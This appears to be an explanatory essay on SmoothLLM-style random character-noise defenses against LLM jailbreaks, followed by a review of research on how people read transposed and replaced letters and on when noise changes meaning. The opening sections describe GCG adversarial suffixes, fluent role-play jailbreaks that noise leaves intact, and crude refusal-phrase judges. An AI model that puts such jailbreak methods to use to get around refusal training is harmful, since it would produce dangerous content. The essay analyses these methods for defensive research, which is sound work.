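# When character-level noise changes meaning and when it does not, for humans and language models

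## What do random-perturbation defenses do, and what do they assume about meaning?

Random-perturbation defenses are meant to stop people from tricking a large language model into giving harmful answers. They make several copies of the user's prompt, change some characters at random in each, run the model on every copy and take a vote over the answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known one and presents it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate such attacks.

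The random noise has to ruin the attack but leave the rest of the prompt clear enough that an honest user still gets a sensible answer. The second requirement needs testing, even though people read past misspellings every day, because the noise these defenses add is much more severe than ordinary typing errors, a language model does not read the way a person does, and some attacks are themselves readable English.

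### Jailbreaks, suffixes and judges

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or weapons instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway.

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, mostly meaningless to a human reader, that a computer search has optimized to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many other jailbreaks are fluent prose, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario wrapped around the request, and work through what the words mean. The best-known search method for suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for strings that make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help, and by default it uses about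 256,000 model queries per suffix.

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. The judge, which can be a human, another language model or a simple rule, decides which answers count as harmful. For GCG, Robey and colleagues used the rule from the attack's own code, which counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. For the open models in their experiments, the list had thirteen entries, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot".

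This judge is crude. It counts an answer as safe if it apologizes and then complies, and as a jailbreak if it only expresses confusion without using any of the listed phrases. The second error matters a good deal here because noise in the prompt tends to confuse a model.

### SmoothLLM step by step

The algorithm's two main settings are the number of copies, N, and the perturbation rate, q, which is the percentage of characters to change.

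1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, independently of the others, apply random noise to q percent of the characters.
3. Send every noisy copy to the model and collect one answer for each.
4. Have the judge label each answer as jailbroken (1) or not (0). If the average of the N labels is above one half, the verdict is "jailbroken"; otherwise, ties included, it is "not jailbroken".
5. Pick at random one of the answers whose label agrees with the verdict, and return it to the user.

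The noise covers the whole prompt. DebugML's *SmoothLLM*, a blog post by the paper's authors, explains that the defense cannot target a suffix because in practice nobody can tell whether a prompt contains one. The post also acknowledges that the noise introduces misspellings into harmless prompts and can lower the quality of the answers.

Voting magnifies whatever the single copies tend to do, so adding copies helps only if the noise defeats the attack on most of them. Suppose the noise defeats an attack on 80% of copies. With ten copies, the chance that six or more still produce a jailbreak is about 0.6%. If the noise defeats the attack on only 20% of copies, that chance rises to about 97%, and the user almost always receives a harmful answer.

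As the paper defines the algorithm, the copies vote only on a label, jailbroken or not, and not on the content of the answer. The user then receives the model's response to one of the damaged copies. If nine copies of a cooking question lead to good answers and the tenth leads to an answer about something else, all ten can carry the same label, and the stray answer has a one in ten chance of being returned. The procedure therefore has no built-in way to correct a misunderstanding, and a good answer to a harmless prompt depends on each copy staying readable.

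The algorithm also has no refusal of its own. It returns a jailbroken answer when most copies are jailbroken, and otherwise returns whatever the model produced for a copy that was not. Any refusal the user sees comes from the model's own training.

Robey and colleagues tested three kinds of noise. The table applies each to a harmless 40-character question at q = 10%, or four changes. The random draws are invented for illustration.

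| Noise | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | `How many minutes should I boil two eggs?` |
| Insertion | A new random character goes in after each of four randomly chosen ones | `How maKny minut7es should% I boil two egrgs?` |
| Replacement | Random characters take the place of four scattered ones | `How man4 min#tes should I bRil two eggq?` |
| Patch | Random characters take the place of four neighboring ones | `How many minutes should I x9&T two eggs?` |

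The paper's term for replacement noise, "swap", could be misread as two letters trading places. That would be transposition, as in "jugde" for "judge", which keeps every letter of the word, whereas replacement discards letters. The new characters come from the 100 printable characters in the programming language Python: digits, capital and small letters, punctuation, and blank characters such as spaces and line breaks. Only 26 of these are small letters, so about three in four replacements put in a character that rarely belongs inside a word. Spaces are as likely to be replaced as any other character, and when one is, two words run together.

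Changing 10% of the characters, or four out of 40, leaves a seven-letter word like "minutes" intact in only about 45% of copies. Longer words are more likely to be damaged because each letter is another chance for a change. Patch noise, by contrast, destroys the verb in the example but leaves every other word intact, so the question lacks the one word that specifies what to do with the eggs.

### How fragile are the suffixes?

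SmoothLLM grew out of the observation that GCG's attack suffixes are sensitive to character changes. Robey and colleagues changed 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the characters in suffixes that GCG had produced for two open models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. The attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every noise level.

The full defense did better still. Without it, GCG succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. With replacement noise and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. The paper's main chart also shows rates below 1% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and PaLM 2, but it plots only the best combination of settings for each model, from tests with five to ten copies and 2% to 20% noise. Some of these models also had low rates without the defense. Suffixes that GCG had optimized on Vicuna worked on 28.7% of requests with GPT-3.5,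 but on only 5.6% with GPT-4 and 1.3% with Claude 1.

It is less clear how much noise a suffix can withstand, because the paper is inconsistent. In its main text, changing 10% of the suffix pushes the success rate below 1% for insertion and patch noise. In the caption of the corresponding chart, that result is for replacement noise. Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which has a chapter on SmoothLLM, repeats both statements. In the blog post, insertion and replacement noise at 10% cut the rate by an order of magnitude. The abstract of *SmoothLLM* as published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) refers to "improved robustness" without giving a percentage.

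In the 2023 paper's tests with two copies and 10% noise over the whole prompt, GCG still succeeded against Vicuna 19.1% of the time under insertion, 13.9% under replacement and 39.8% under patch noise. For Llama 2 the figures were 2.8%, 3.1% and 11.0%. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both are jailbroken, so the success rate for a single noisy copy must be at least as high as these figures. On Vicuna that means at least about 14% for replacement and 40% for patches, well above 1%. According to the paper's appendix, the fragility chart was based on runs of SmoothLLM with two to ten copies, which may explain its lower numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the chart covers noise in the suffix alone. Still, 10% noise probably weakens a GCG suffix considerably, with patches weakening it least, and getting below 1% probably takes a vote over several copies.

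The crude judge also skewed these results. With four or fewer copies, raising the noise to 20% sometimes increased the measured success rate. Robey and colleagues traced this to replies that described the prompt as "a series of unrelated words and symbols". Such replies don't help an attacker, but the judge counted them as jailbreaks because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The researchers call the point at which this begins the incoherency threshold, and conclude that q has to stay small enough for the prompt to keep its "semantic content".

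Even the undefended rates depend on the test. The 98% and 51% come from a set of 520 harmful requests, 24 of which ask for nearly the same thing, instructions for building a bomb. On JBB-Behaviors, a later benchmark with its own attack prompts and judge, GCG succeeded 58% of the time against undefended Vicuna and 2% against undefended Llama 2. SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 5% noise, brought both rates down to 1%. That is still a large improvement for Vicuna, but the drop of one percentage point for Llama 2 could easily be chance.

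These results all come from tests of 2023 models, two of them small even then, against one generation of attacks. They show that changing a few characters can disable a GCG suffix. How well newer models handle noisy text and how noise affects other kinds of jailbreak are separate questions.

### Three assumptions in one

These defenses rest on three assumptions that can hold or fail separately. The phrase "semantic invariance", the idea that the noise changes the spelling but not the meaning, does not distinguish between them.

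The assumption that matters to ordinary users is that noise leaves a harmless prompt understandable enough to get the same answer as before. The blog post illustrates this with a defense that replaces every character in the prompt, which would stop all jailbreaks but be useless. Realistic noise levels preserve meaning to varying degrees, and Robey and colleagues measured noticeable losses on harmless tasks even at q = 5%.

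Attack fragility is the assumption that noise stops an attack from working. It is the assumption that the 2023 experiments directly support, at least for GCG. The paper's formal guarantee requires a stricter version, in which the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if and only if k or more of the suffix's characters change. Real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a looser condition, says the strict one "rarely holds in practice".

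The third assumption, refusal preservation, gets the least attention. After the noise breaks the suffix, the harmful request remains, and the model has to recognize and refuse it even though some of its characters are also wrong. The definition of k-instability does not cover this assumption, because it varies only the suffix, while the algorithm perturbs the request as well. Robey and colleagues give an example in which the assumption failed harmlessly. At 20% noise, a model that should have refused to help build a website for cheating on exams answered that the prompt made no sense. It produced nothing harmful, but it had failed to understand the request rather than refused it. The worrying case is a request damaged enough to get past the model's refusal training but still clear enough to answer.

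All three assumptions can hold together when the suffix is meaningless. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 was 168 characters long, of which the suffix made up about 95. At q = 10%, the defense changes 16 characters, on average nine in the suffix and seven in the request. Because both parts are changed at the same rate, the defense works only if the changes disrupt the suffix much more than the request.

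There are good reasons to expect noise to break a GCG suffix before it makes the rest of the prompt illegible. A reader who sees "bRil two eggq" can use the surviving letters, the neighboring words and knowledge of what people usually ask about eggs. English spelling carries far more information than anyone needs to identify a word. A GCG suffix lacks this redundancy. The search chose its tokens for their combined effect on a model, and a wrong character can break one token into several others. When Robey and colleagues tried to design an attack on their own defense, noisy copies of the same suffix had different numbers of tokens, and their calculation no longer worked. They did not test whether this is why noise disables suffixes, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Whatever the cause, some noise levels break the suffix and leave the rest of the prompt legible, and SmoothLLM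 has to operate within that range.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examine jailbreaks that read as normal prose. These attacks depend on what the prompt as a whole means, so there is no short stretch of text whose removal would stop them from working. A few wrong characters do not change the meaning of a role-play scenario, so by their reasoning the noise should leave the attack in place and the vote should return whatever the undefended model would have answered.

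Once noise is added, role-play attacks like these and harmless questions both depend on the model's ability to understand misspelled English. Noise heavy enough to stop the attack will therefore tend to destroy the meaning of the harmless question too. A model that is better at reading damaged text makes this problem worse for the defense, because that ability helps attackers as well as honest users. GCG suffixes didn't pose this problem because they never depended on the model understanding English.

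This is only a tendency. A long, carefully built pretext may depend on details that a short question does not have, and SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated method that writes fluent jailbreaks, from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. These drops show that noise can hinder readable attacks, but not why. The same drops would appear whether the noise kept the model from following the pretext or made the prompt look odd enough that the model was more likely to refuse.

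SmoothLLM can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful prompts. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, it raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks against Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. SmoothLLM's four creators later worked with Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) on *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, which keeps the copies and the vote but rewords the prompt instead of misspelling it.

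## How well do people read words whose letters have been moved or replaced?

The popular belief that bad spelling leaves meaning intact comes largely from a short text that circulated online in September 2003. Its author had scrambled the inner letters of most of the longer words. According to the text, research at Cambridge University had found that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place, because people read each word as a whole. Most people could read the text easily, which made the claim convincing.

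Nobody at Cambridge had done the research. Staff at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge laboratory that studies reading, traced the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson had found that scrambling the middles of words had little or no effect on how well skilled readers understood a text. On their web page, *The 'Cambridge email'*, the Cambridge researchers accept that people cope surprisingly well with scrambled letters, but they reject the email's claim that letter order is unimportant and its explanation of why people cope.

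The 2003 text's claim does not hold for every sentence scrambled by the same rule. On an older page of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, Matt Davis turned a news report into "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". Every word keeps its first and last letters, but few people will recognize "manslaughter" at a glance. The 2003 text was easy for other reasons. The rule cannot change words of two or three letters, so "the", "be" and "you" stayed intact and showed the grammar. Many of the moved letters had only swapped with a neighbor, the scrambled words still sounded roughly right, none of them spelled another word, and the content was predictable.

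Readers use the separate letters to recognize a word, so the explanation that they recognize words as wholes also fails. If it were right, a long word in very faint print should be easier to make out than a single letter, because the word contains more information. But Denis Pelli and colleagues found in 2003 that people's success with faint words depended entirely on how well they could identify the separate letters. It is still unclear exactly how readers register which letters are present and in what order.

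### Three ways to measure it

In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not, while researchers record their speed and errors. People take longer to reject a made-up string that resembles a real word, and more often mistake it for the word. In *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021) gave 36 students 240 such decisions. A quarter of the strings were words with two letters transposed, such as "jugde", and another quarter were words with two letters replaced, such as "jupte". The students were much slower to reject the transposed strings than the replaced ones, and more often accepted the transposed strings as words.

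People mistake "jugde" for "judge" more readily than they mistake "jupte" for it, even though both strings have two wrong letters in the same two places. This is called the transposed-letter effect. It persisted in an earlier experiment by the same group, which showed the letters one at a time, each for a fifth of a second and in its own position in the string. This should have made the order clear, but transposed strings still produced about 28 percentage points more errors than strings with replaced letters.

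Masked priming measures what the brain extracts from a string before the reader has time to puzzle over it. Participants have to recognize a real word, such as JUDGE, after another string appears for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. They recognize JUDGE faster after "jugde" than after "junpe". Seeing "jugde" also speeds recognition of COURT, which is related to "judge" in meaning but not in spelling, so the transposed string must have activated some of the meaning of "judge".

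The third method records eye movements during ordinary reading. In one version, a misspelled preview stands in for a word further along the line. The computer swaps in the correct word while the reader's eyes are jumping toward it, and most readers never notice. Any delay on the correct word therefore comes from what the reader saw of the preview before looking directly at it. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (Lee, Pagán and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 100 students and staff at a British university. Readers looked at the word for an average of 250 milliseconds before moving on when the preview was correct (such as "monkey"), 257 when two letters were transposed ("mnokey"), and 290 when two letters were replaced ("mrekey"). Replacing two letters therefore delayed readers about six times as much as transposing them.

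The participants also took tests of spelling, vocabulary, reading comprehension and memory. Those who scored better on the language tests read faster overall, but hardly any of the scores predicted how much transposed or replaced letters hindered a reader. The participants were a narrow group, mostly students of about 20 with no reading difficulties. Studies of children suggest that tolerance for misplaced letters grows as reading improves, and in one study the difference between the effects of transposed and replaced letters was smaller for adults with dyslexia. Among practiced readers, though, the pattern seems to be nearly universal.

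### The cost in ordinary reading

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested how people read when the errors stay on the page, rather than being corrected after an instant as they are in a preview. Thirty students at Durham read eighty sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, every content word of five or more letters had transposed letters, which affected about 40% of all words. One altered sentence was "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help."

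People read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Transposing inner letters slowed them to 227 (11% slower), transposing letters at the ends of words to 189 (26%), and transposing letters at the beginnings to 163 (36%). Readers made more fixations, held each one longer and, when the transpositions were at the beginnings of words, went back over the text more often. They answered the comprehension questions accurately, but half of them reported a few words they had not understood. The researchers point out that the real slowdown is probably larger, because they did not alter any short words.

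Replaced letters slowed reading far more in a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, which Rayner and colleagues cite. The table converts the 2006 reading rates into reading times so that both experiments are on the same scale.

| Position of the change | Transposed (2006) | Replaced with similar-looking letters (1975) | Replaced with dissimilar letters (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 1.1 times normal ("probelm") | 2 times ("pncblem") | 3 times ("prkylem") |
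| End | 1.3 times ("problme") | 2 times ("problnc") | 3 times ("problky") |
| Beginning | 1.6 times ("rpoblem") | 2.5 times ("qroblem") | 4 times ("fyoblem") |

The two experiments used different texts, and the 2006 paper does not give the share of words altered in the earlier one, so the ratios between the columns are rough. Still, the worst transposition slowed readers less than the mildest replacement. Readers in the 1975 experiment also understood less in every replacement condition except the one with similar-looking inner letters. Comprehension matters more here than reading time, because a reader can slow down and still get the meaning.

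According to Lee and colleagues' summary, a 2008 study by White, Johnson, Liversedge and Rayner found that damage to a word's outer letters disrupted reading more than damage to its inner letters, and damage to the first letters disrupted it most. The first and last letters seem to matter for different reasons. When Johnson and Eisler filled the spaces between words with hash signs, the first letter kept its advantage over the inner letters but the last letter lost it. The last letter is apparently easy to see because a blank follows it. The first letter matters for word recognition itself, perhaps because it narrows down the possible words.

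Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, compared 20 young adults with 20 people over 65, using sentences adapted from the 2008 study. Although older eyes resolve fine detail less well, both groups answered about 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, with or without transpositions. When asked afterwards to circle any words they did not understand, 31 of the 40 participants circled none of the transposed ones. This is better than the Durham result, but the participants had already read the sentences once.

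Both age groups also had the most trouble when the beginnings of words were damaged and the least when inner letters were. Damaged beginnings slowed older readers by about half a second more per sentence than younger ones, and the older readers spent that extra time rereading. In a second experiment, the computer corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. Older readers seem to recognize the words as easily as younger readers at first, then check them more carefully.

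Transposed letters slow readers more when the spaces between words are missing. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, showed French students seven-word sentences in which three words could contain a transposition well inside the word. A transposition added 67 milliseconds to the total time spent looking at a word with normal spacing, and 83 without spaces. The difference is modest and was not reliable in the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, but the transpositions were also of the mildest kind. A reader of unspaced text has to recognize each word to find where the next one starts, so an error in one word can make a neighboring word harder to read.

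### Why order is looser than identity

The transposed-letter effect refuted what had been the standard account. In the interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, every letter occupies a numbered slot, and a string resembles a word to the extent that the same letters sit in the same slots. "Jugde" and "jupte" both match "judge" in slots one, two and five. The model therefore predicts that people will find them equally similar to "judge", but people find "jugde" more similar.

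One way to repair this is to keep the slots but let each letter also count toward nearby ones. In the overlap model, which Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea proposed in 2008, the reader sees which letters are there but is unsure exactly where. The evidence for each letter is strongest at its true position and falls off on either side along a bell curve. The G in "jugde" gives some support to a G one place later, and the D to a D one place earlier, so the string still supports "judge". In "jupte", no letter supports a D or a G. The model also predicts that the benefit shrinks as the transposed letters get further apart.

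A second family of models uses no slots and instead records which letters come before which others. "Judge" consists of ten ordered pairs, called open bigrams because the letters need not be adjacent: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. "Jugde" contains nine of them, all but DG, while "jupte" contains three (JU, JE and UE). In these models, tolerance for transposition follows from how the brain stores letter order, without assuming that letter positions are blurred. Some versions give extra weight to pairs near the start of the word, or pairs whose letters are close together, to account for the importance of the outer letters.

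Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, tried to explain the effect from vision alone, without letter pairs and without any knowledge of words. They first measured how long people take to find one letter among copies of another, and from these times they built ten artificial neurons, each of which responds more strongly to some letter shapes than to others. A neuron's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the single letters. For two letters,

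r(AB) = w₁r(A) + w₂r(B),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the first and second positions. Transposing the letters changes the response by (w₁ − w₂)(r(A) − r(B)). If the weights are nearly equal, this is close to zero however different the letters look. Replacing B with C changes the response by w₂(r(B) − r(C)), which is small only if B and C look alike. The formula thus covers the transposed-letter effect and also fits the 1975 finding that "pncblem" is easier than "prkylem".

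The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took to reject 450 non-words in a lexical decision task, compared with 0.36 for a standard measure that counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. The model has more adjustable parameters than that measure, but it still predicted the times better when the researchers fitted it to half of the participants and tested it on the other half, and so did a version with only five parameters. Brain scans suggested that the code is probably in a region that processes the shapes of objects, though the correlation there was weak, at 0.16.

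Another account, by Norris and Kinoshita in 2012, treats reading as inference from noisy evidence. A reader who has identified the letters R, E, A and D but not yet their order can already settle on "read", because "read" is a word and "raed" isn't. A replaced letter prevents this because it is evidence for the wrong letter.

Experiments have not settled which account is right, and more than one may be. If the blur comes from vision in general, it should affect letters, digits and symbols alike. Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, showed 32 people two six-character strings in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. When two neighboring characters were swapped, participants missed the change in 52% of the letter strings, 38% of the digit strings and 34% of the symbol strings. When two neighboring characters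 were replaced, they missed it in only 20%, 16% and 18%. All three kinds of character showed the effect, as general blur would predict, but letters showed it most, so part of the effect is probably specific to letters. An earlier priming study had found no such difference. Perea and colleagues favored letter-specific coding after they shaded each letter of a string slightly darker than the one before, as an extra cue to order, and found that it didn't help.

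The dispute matters little for perturbation defenses. All these accounts except rigid slots, which the evidence rules out, imply that replacing a letter disrupts reading more than moving one.

### Where the tolerance runs out

Tolerance for misplaced letters helps only when the result is not itself a word. "Trial" and "trail", or "calm" and "clam", look nearly the same but have unrelated meanings. Agrawal and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how similar two words looked and how similar their meanings were among the 32 words in their scanning experiment. A scrambled word can also have several solutions. Davis's page includes a sentence devised by Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or seraphs with pintos and petals. Readers would normally use the surrounding words to choose, but here the other nouns are scrambled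 too.

Numbers give readers even less information for correcting errors. Ordonez Magro, Grainger and Majerus (2026), in *The benefit of simultaneous versus sequential presentation of memoranda in working memory*, point out that digits can occur in any order, as on a bank card, whereas letter combinations obey rules. This may be one reason why people notice transposed digits more often than transposed letters. It also means that a reader who misses the change has little chance of recovering the original number, because 7286 and 7826 are equally plausible, whereas a misspelled word usually has only one plausible correction.

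Most of this research used English, Spanish or French, and readers cope less well with moved letters in some other writing systems. In 2007, Velan and Frost tested people fluent in both Hebrew and English and found that transposed letters badly impaired their reading of Hebrew but hardly affected their reading of English. Because the same people read both, the difference must lie in the languages. Most Hebrew words are built around a root of three consonants, and the same consonants in another order often make a different root. One study of Korean likewise found no benefit from showing the right characters in the wrong positions.

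Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Coding of Morpheme Position Information in Tibetan Reading*, describe these exceptions and report that Tibetan is not among them. They tracked the eye movements of 60 native readers as they read sentences containing a two-part noun whose parts were in the right order, transposed, or replaced with unrelated ones. Readers spent the least time on the correct nouns, more on the transposed ones and the most on the replaced ones. Each part was a whole syllable with its own meaning, so the closest English equivalent is "casebook" for "bookcase", except that the transposed Tibetan nouns never formed another word.

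Transposing characters can make a different word in Chinese too. For example, 领带 means "necktie" and 带领 means "to lead". Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *The sequence effect*, asked students to pick out real words among four-character strings. The students wrongly accepted 16% of the strings with the first two characters transposed, 22% of those with the middle two transposed and 28% of those with the last two transposed. Chinese readers seem to check order most strictly at the start of a word and less strictly toward its end, whereas in English the last letters matter more than the inner ones. The experiment did not include strings with replaced characters, so it does not show how much worse those would be.

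### What replacement noise does to a reader

SmoothLLM's replacement noise discards letters instead of moving them, so the relevant evidence is how well people read words with replaced letters, such as "jupte" and "prkylem". The 2003 internet text and the 11% loss for transposed inner letters involve moving letters, which is a milder kind of damage.

Random replacement is also harsher than the laboratory replaced-letter conditions in several respects. Its random characters rarely resemble the letters they replace. It affects first letters as often as any others, so at q = 10% about one word in ten loses its first letter. It also alters short grammatical words, which were intact in the 2003 text and helped people read it. When it joins two words, the reader also has to find the boundary between them.

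Replacement noise at q = 10% usually puts fewer wrong letters in a word than the 1975 examples, most of which have two in a seven-letter word. In a 40-character prompt, a given seven-letter word has one wrong character 42% of the time and two or more only 13% of the time. The open-bigram count gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A seven-letter word has 21 ordered pairs of letters. Transposing two neighbors leaves 20 of them, replacing one letter leaves 15, and replacing two leaves 10. By this measure, one replaced letter does more damage than a transposition, but the word keeps most of its pairs, and the intact words around it can help the reader identify it.

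At q = 20%, the highest value Robey and colleagues tested, the same seven-letter word stays intact only 18% of the time and has two or more wrong characters 43% of the time. In those 43% of cases, the word would be at least as damaged as the ones that tripled people's reading time and impaired their understanding in 1975.

None of these experiments closely matches the other two kinds of noise, insertion and patch noise. Insertion keeps all of a word's letters in their original order, so "minut7es" still contains all 21 letter pairs from "minutes". If open-bigram models are right, words with insertions should be easier to read than words with replacements at the same rate. Patch noise can wipe out a whole word, as it did "boil" in the egg question, leaving no letters for any of these mechanisms to work on.

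## When does damage to the letters change what a sentence says?

Damage to the letters changes what a sentence says only when the reader recovers the wrong word or no word. A reader who works out that "prkylem" is "problem" still gets the original meaning, however long it takes. The number of wrong characters matters less to the meaning than which words the damaged string could stand for.

### Three outcomes of an edit

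A wrong character usually produces a non-word with one obvious reading. "Landl#rd" can hardly be anything but "landlord", even without context.

Some non-words can be read as more than one word. Northwestern University (2015) describes a project to repair digital transcriptions of old books, in which a black dot marks each character that the transcribers could not read. The collection has about 50,000 texts and roughly five million incomplete words. For example, "lo•e" could be "love", "lose", "lone" or "lore". The string alone does not show which word was printed, but software can rank the candidates by how well they fit the nearby text.

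Context often shows which word was meant. *Missing-Text Reconstruction* (Glassy, 2004) presents a program that fills holes in damaged documents, and gives the example "the elder was n??ed Artaxerxes". The fragment "n??ed" also fits inside "launched" and "indeed", so a program that looks only at those five characters has several candidates. A person reading the whole phrase will think of "named" at once. Sometimes even an expert needs more than the word itself. Glassy quotes an example from a book about manuscripts, in which the Latin abbreviation "mia" can stand for *miseria* (misery) or *misericordia* (mercy).

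An edit can also produce a different real word, number or instruction, which is the worst case because nothing on the page shows the error.

| Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is now open | The bridge is not open | Reverses the statement |
| A causal link | A casual link | Turns a scientific claim into a vague one |
| Take 15 mg | Take 75 mg | Multiplies the dose by five |
| The hearing is on 12 May | The hearing is on 17 May | Moves the date |
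| Send it to Maria | Send it to Marie | Changes the recipient |
| `if age < 18` | `if age > 18` | Selects adults instead of children |

Each of these changes replaces a single character, except the one between "causal" and "casual", which swaps two adjacent letters. The example also shows why the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. The same problem arises with the mathematical guarantees for these defenses.

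### How many words survive?

Suppose each character has an independent chance q of being replaced. A word of L letters then stays intact with probability

(1 − q)^L.

At q = 10%, about 59% of five-letter words and 43% of eight-letter words are unchanged. SmoothLLM changes a fixed number of characters instead of changing each one independently with probability q, so its figures differ slightly, but the formula is close enough for prompts of ordinary length.

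The request "Please write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the heater" has 53 letters in twelve words, which range from one to eight letters long. Adding up each word's probability of being damaged gives the average number of damaged words in a noisy copy.

| Noise (q) | Words intact | Words with one wrong character | Words with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
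| 20% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

These averages somewhat overstate how much of the message survives, because short words are the most likely to stay intact and carry the least information. At 10% noise, "to" stays intact in 81% of copies but "landlord" in only 43%. Of the seven words that specify the task (write, polite, email, asking, landlord, fix, heater), about four stay intact on average. The noise also replaces about one of the eleven spaces.

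Even so, a person would understand most copies at 10%. Usually only one word has two or more wrong characters, and most of the single errors leave one obvious reading. A reader who loses "polite" or "please" will still write roughly the right email, but one who loses "heater" may not know what the landlord should fix. At 20%, more than half the words contain an error, and the reader has to repair each one using nearby words that are often damaged too.

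### Why random characters seldom make new words

Replacement noise draws from 100 printable characters, most of which cannot turn one English word into another. The word "now" is unusually vulnerable, since changing one letter can turn it into at least fourteen common words, including "not", "new", "how" and "low". Three positions and 100 characters give 300 equally likely single replacements, so a replacement in "now" makes one of those words about 5% of the time. If the noise used only lowercase letters, the figure would be about 18%.

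Longer words have fewer neighbors. "Heater" has about six ("header", "healer", "heated", "beater", "neater" and "seater"), so its chance of becoming another word is 1%, and "landlord" has none. By a rough count over the landlord request, 10% noise creates a new lowercase word in about three copies out of a hundred but damages more than four words per copy, so fewer than one damaged word in a hundred becomes a different word. Most of these changes are harmless, such as "to" becoming "do", but "polite" can become "police".

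Capital letters raise the figures a little because people will read "noT" as "not", though a capital in the middle of a word shows that something has gone wrong.

Human typing errors are more likely than random noise to produce real words. People mostly hit letters rather than symbols such as percent signs, and they confuse words that sound alike or that they are used to typing, such as "their" and "there" or "form" and "from". Spelling checkers then catch the non-words and leave the real words in place, and automatic correction sometimes turns a harmless non-word into the wrong word. The errors that remain in a finished text are therefore the more deceptive ones, whereas the damage from random noise is usually visible.

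Numbers are an exception. When noise hits a digit, 9 of the 100 possible replacements are other digits, and another 6 are blank characters that make the digit disappear. For a two-digit dose such as "15 mg", noise at 10% produces a different number with no visible damage in nearly 3% of copies. Since SmoothLLM answers from one randomly chosen copy, a user who asks about that dose would have roughly the same chance of getting an answer about a different one. In a further 16% of copies, the damage is visible, as in "1# mg", but the original number can't be recovered. Replacing the decimal point in "1.5 mg" with a 6 also changes the dose, to 165 mg.

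Code is similar because many operators are single characters that can stand in the same place. In the Python expression `x*2`, any of nine characters (+, -, /, %, &, |, ^, < and >) could replace the asterisk and leave an expression that is valid for whole numbers. The program may then run without an error message and compute the wrong result.

### How much missing text can people restore?

People can repair damaged prose because English is redundant, meaning that its letters are far more predictable than they would be if writers chose each one independently. Claude Shannon measured this with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A participant guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. After a wrong guess, the participant learned the correct letter and moved on. In a typical passage of 129 characters, the participant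 guessed 89 correctly, or 69%.

In a harder version, the participant kept guessing until the letter was right. Of 102 characters, 79 needed only one guess and 8 needed two, but another 8 needed more than five. First guesses improved with context, from 18% correct with no preceding letters (when the best guess was a space) to 47% with three and 80% with 100.

From these counts Shannon calculated how much information each letter adds, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If all 27 characters were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.75 bits. In English, with the 100 preceding letters known, each carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, which makes the language roughly 75% redundant.

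This does not mean that a reader can restore any three quarters of the letters from the remaining quarter. The participants guessed wrong mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several letters could plausibly come next. A compression scheme can keep those letters and drop the predictable ones, but random noise destroys both kinds at the same rate, and the unpredictable letters are the hardest to restore from context.

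Eckler (1982), in *Compression of English Text*, raises a related objection to a test that Shannon had cited. Six people saw FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN ("fact is stranger than fiction"), a phrase with about half of its characters removed, and restored an average of 93% of what was missing. Eckler notes that the phrase is trite and that people would have found an unfamiliar one harder. The choice of deletions also made the task easier, since they removed all the vowels and spaces but only one consonant. Eckler thinks that removing even half of a text by a fixed rule is likely to cause severe difficulties.

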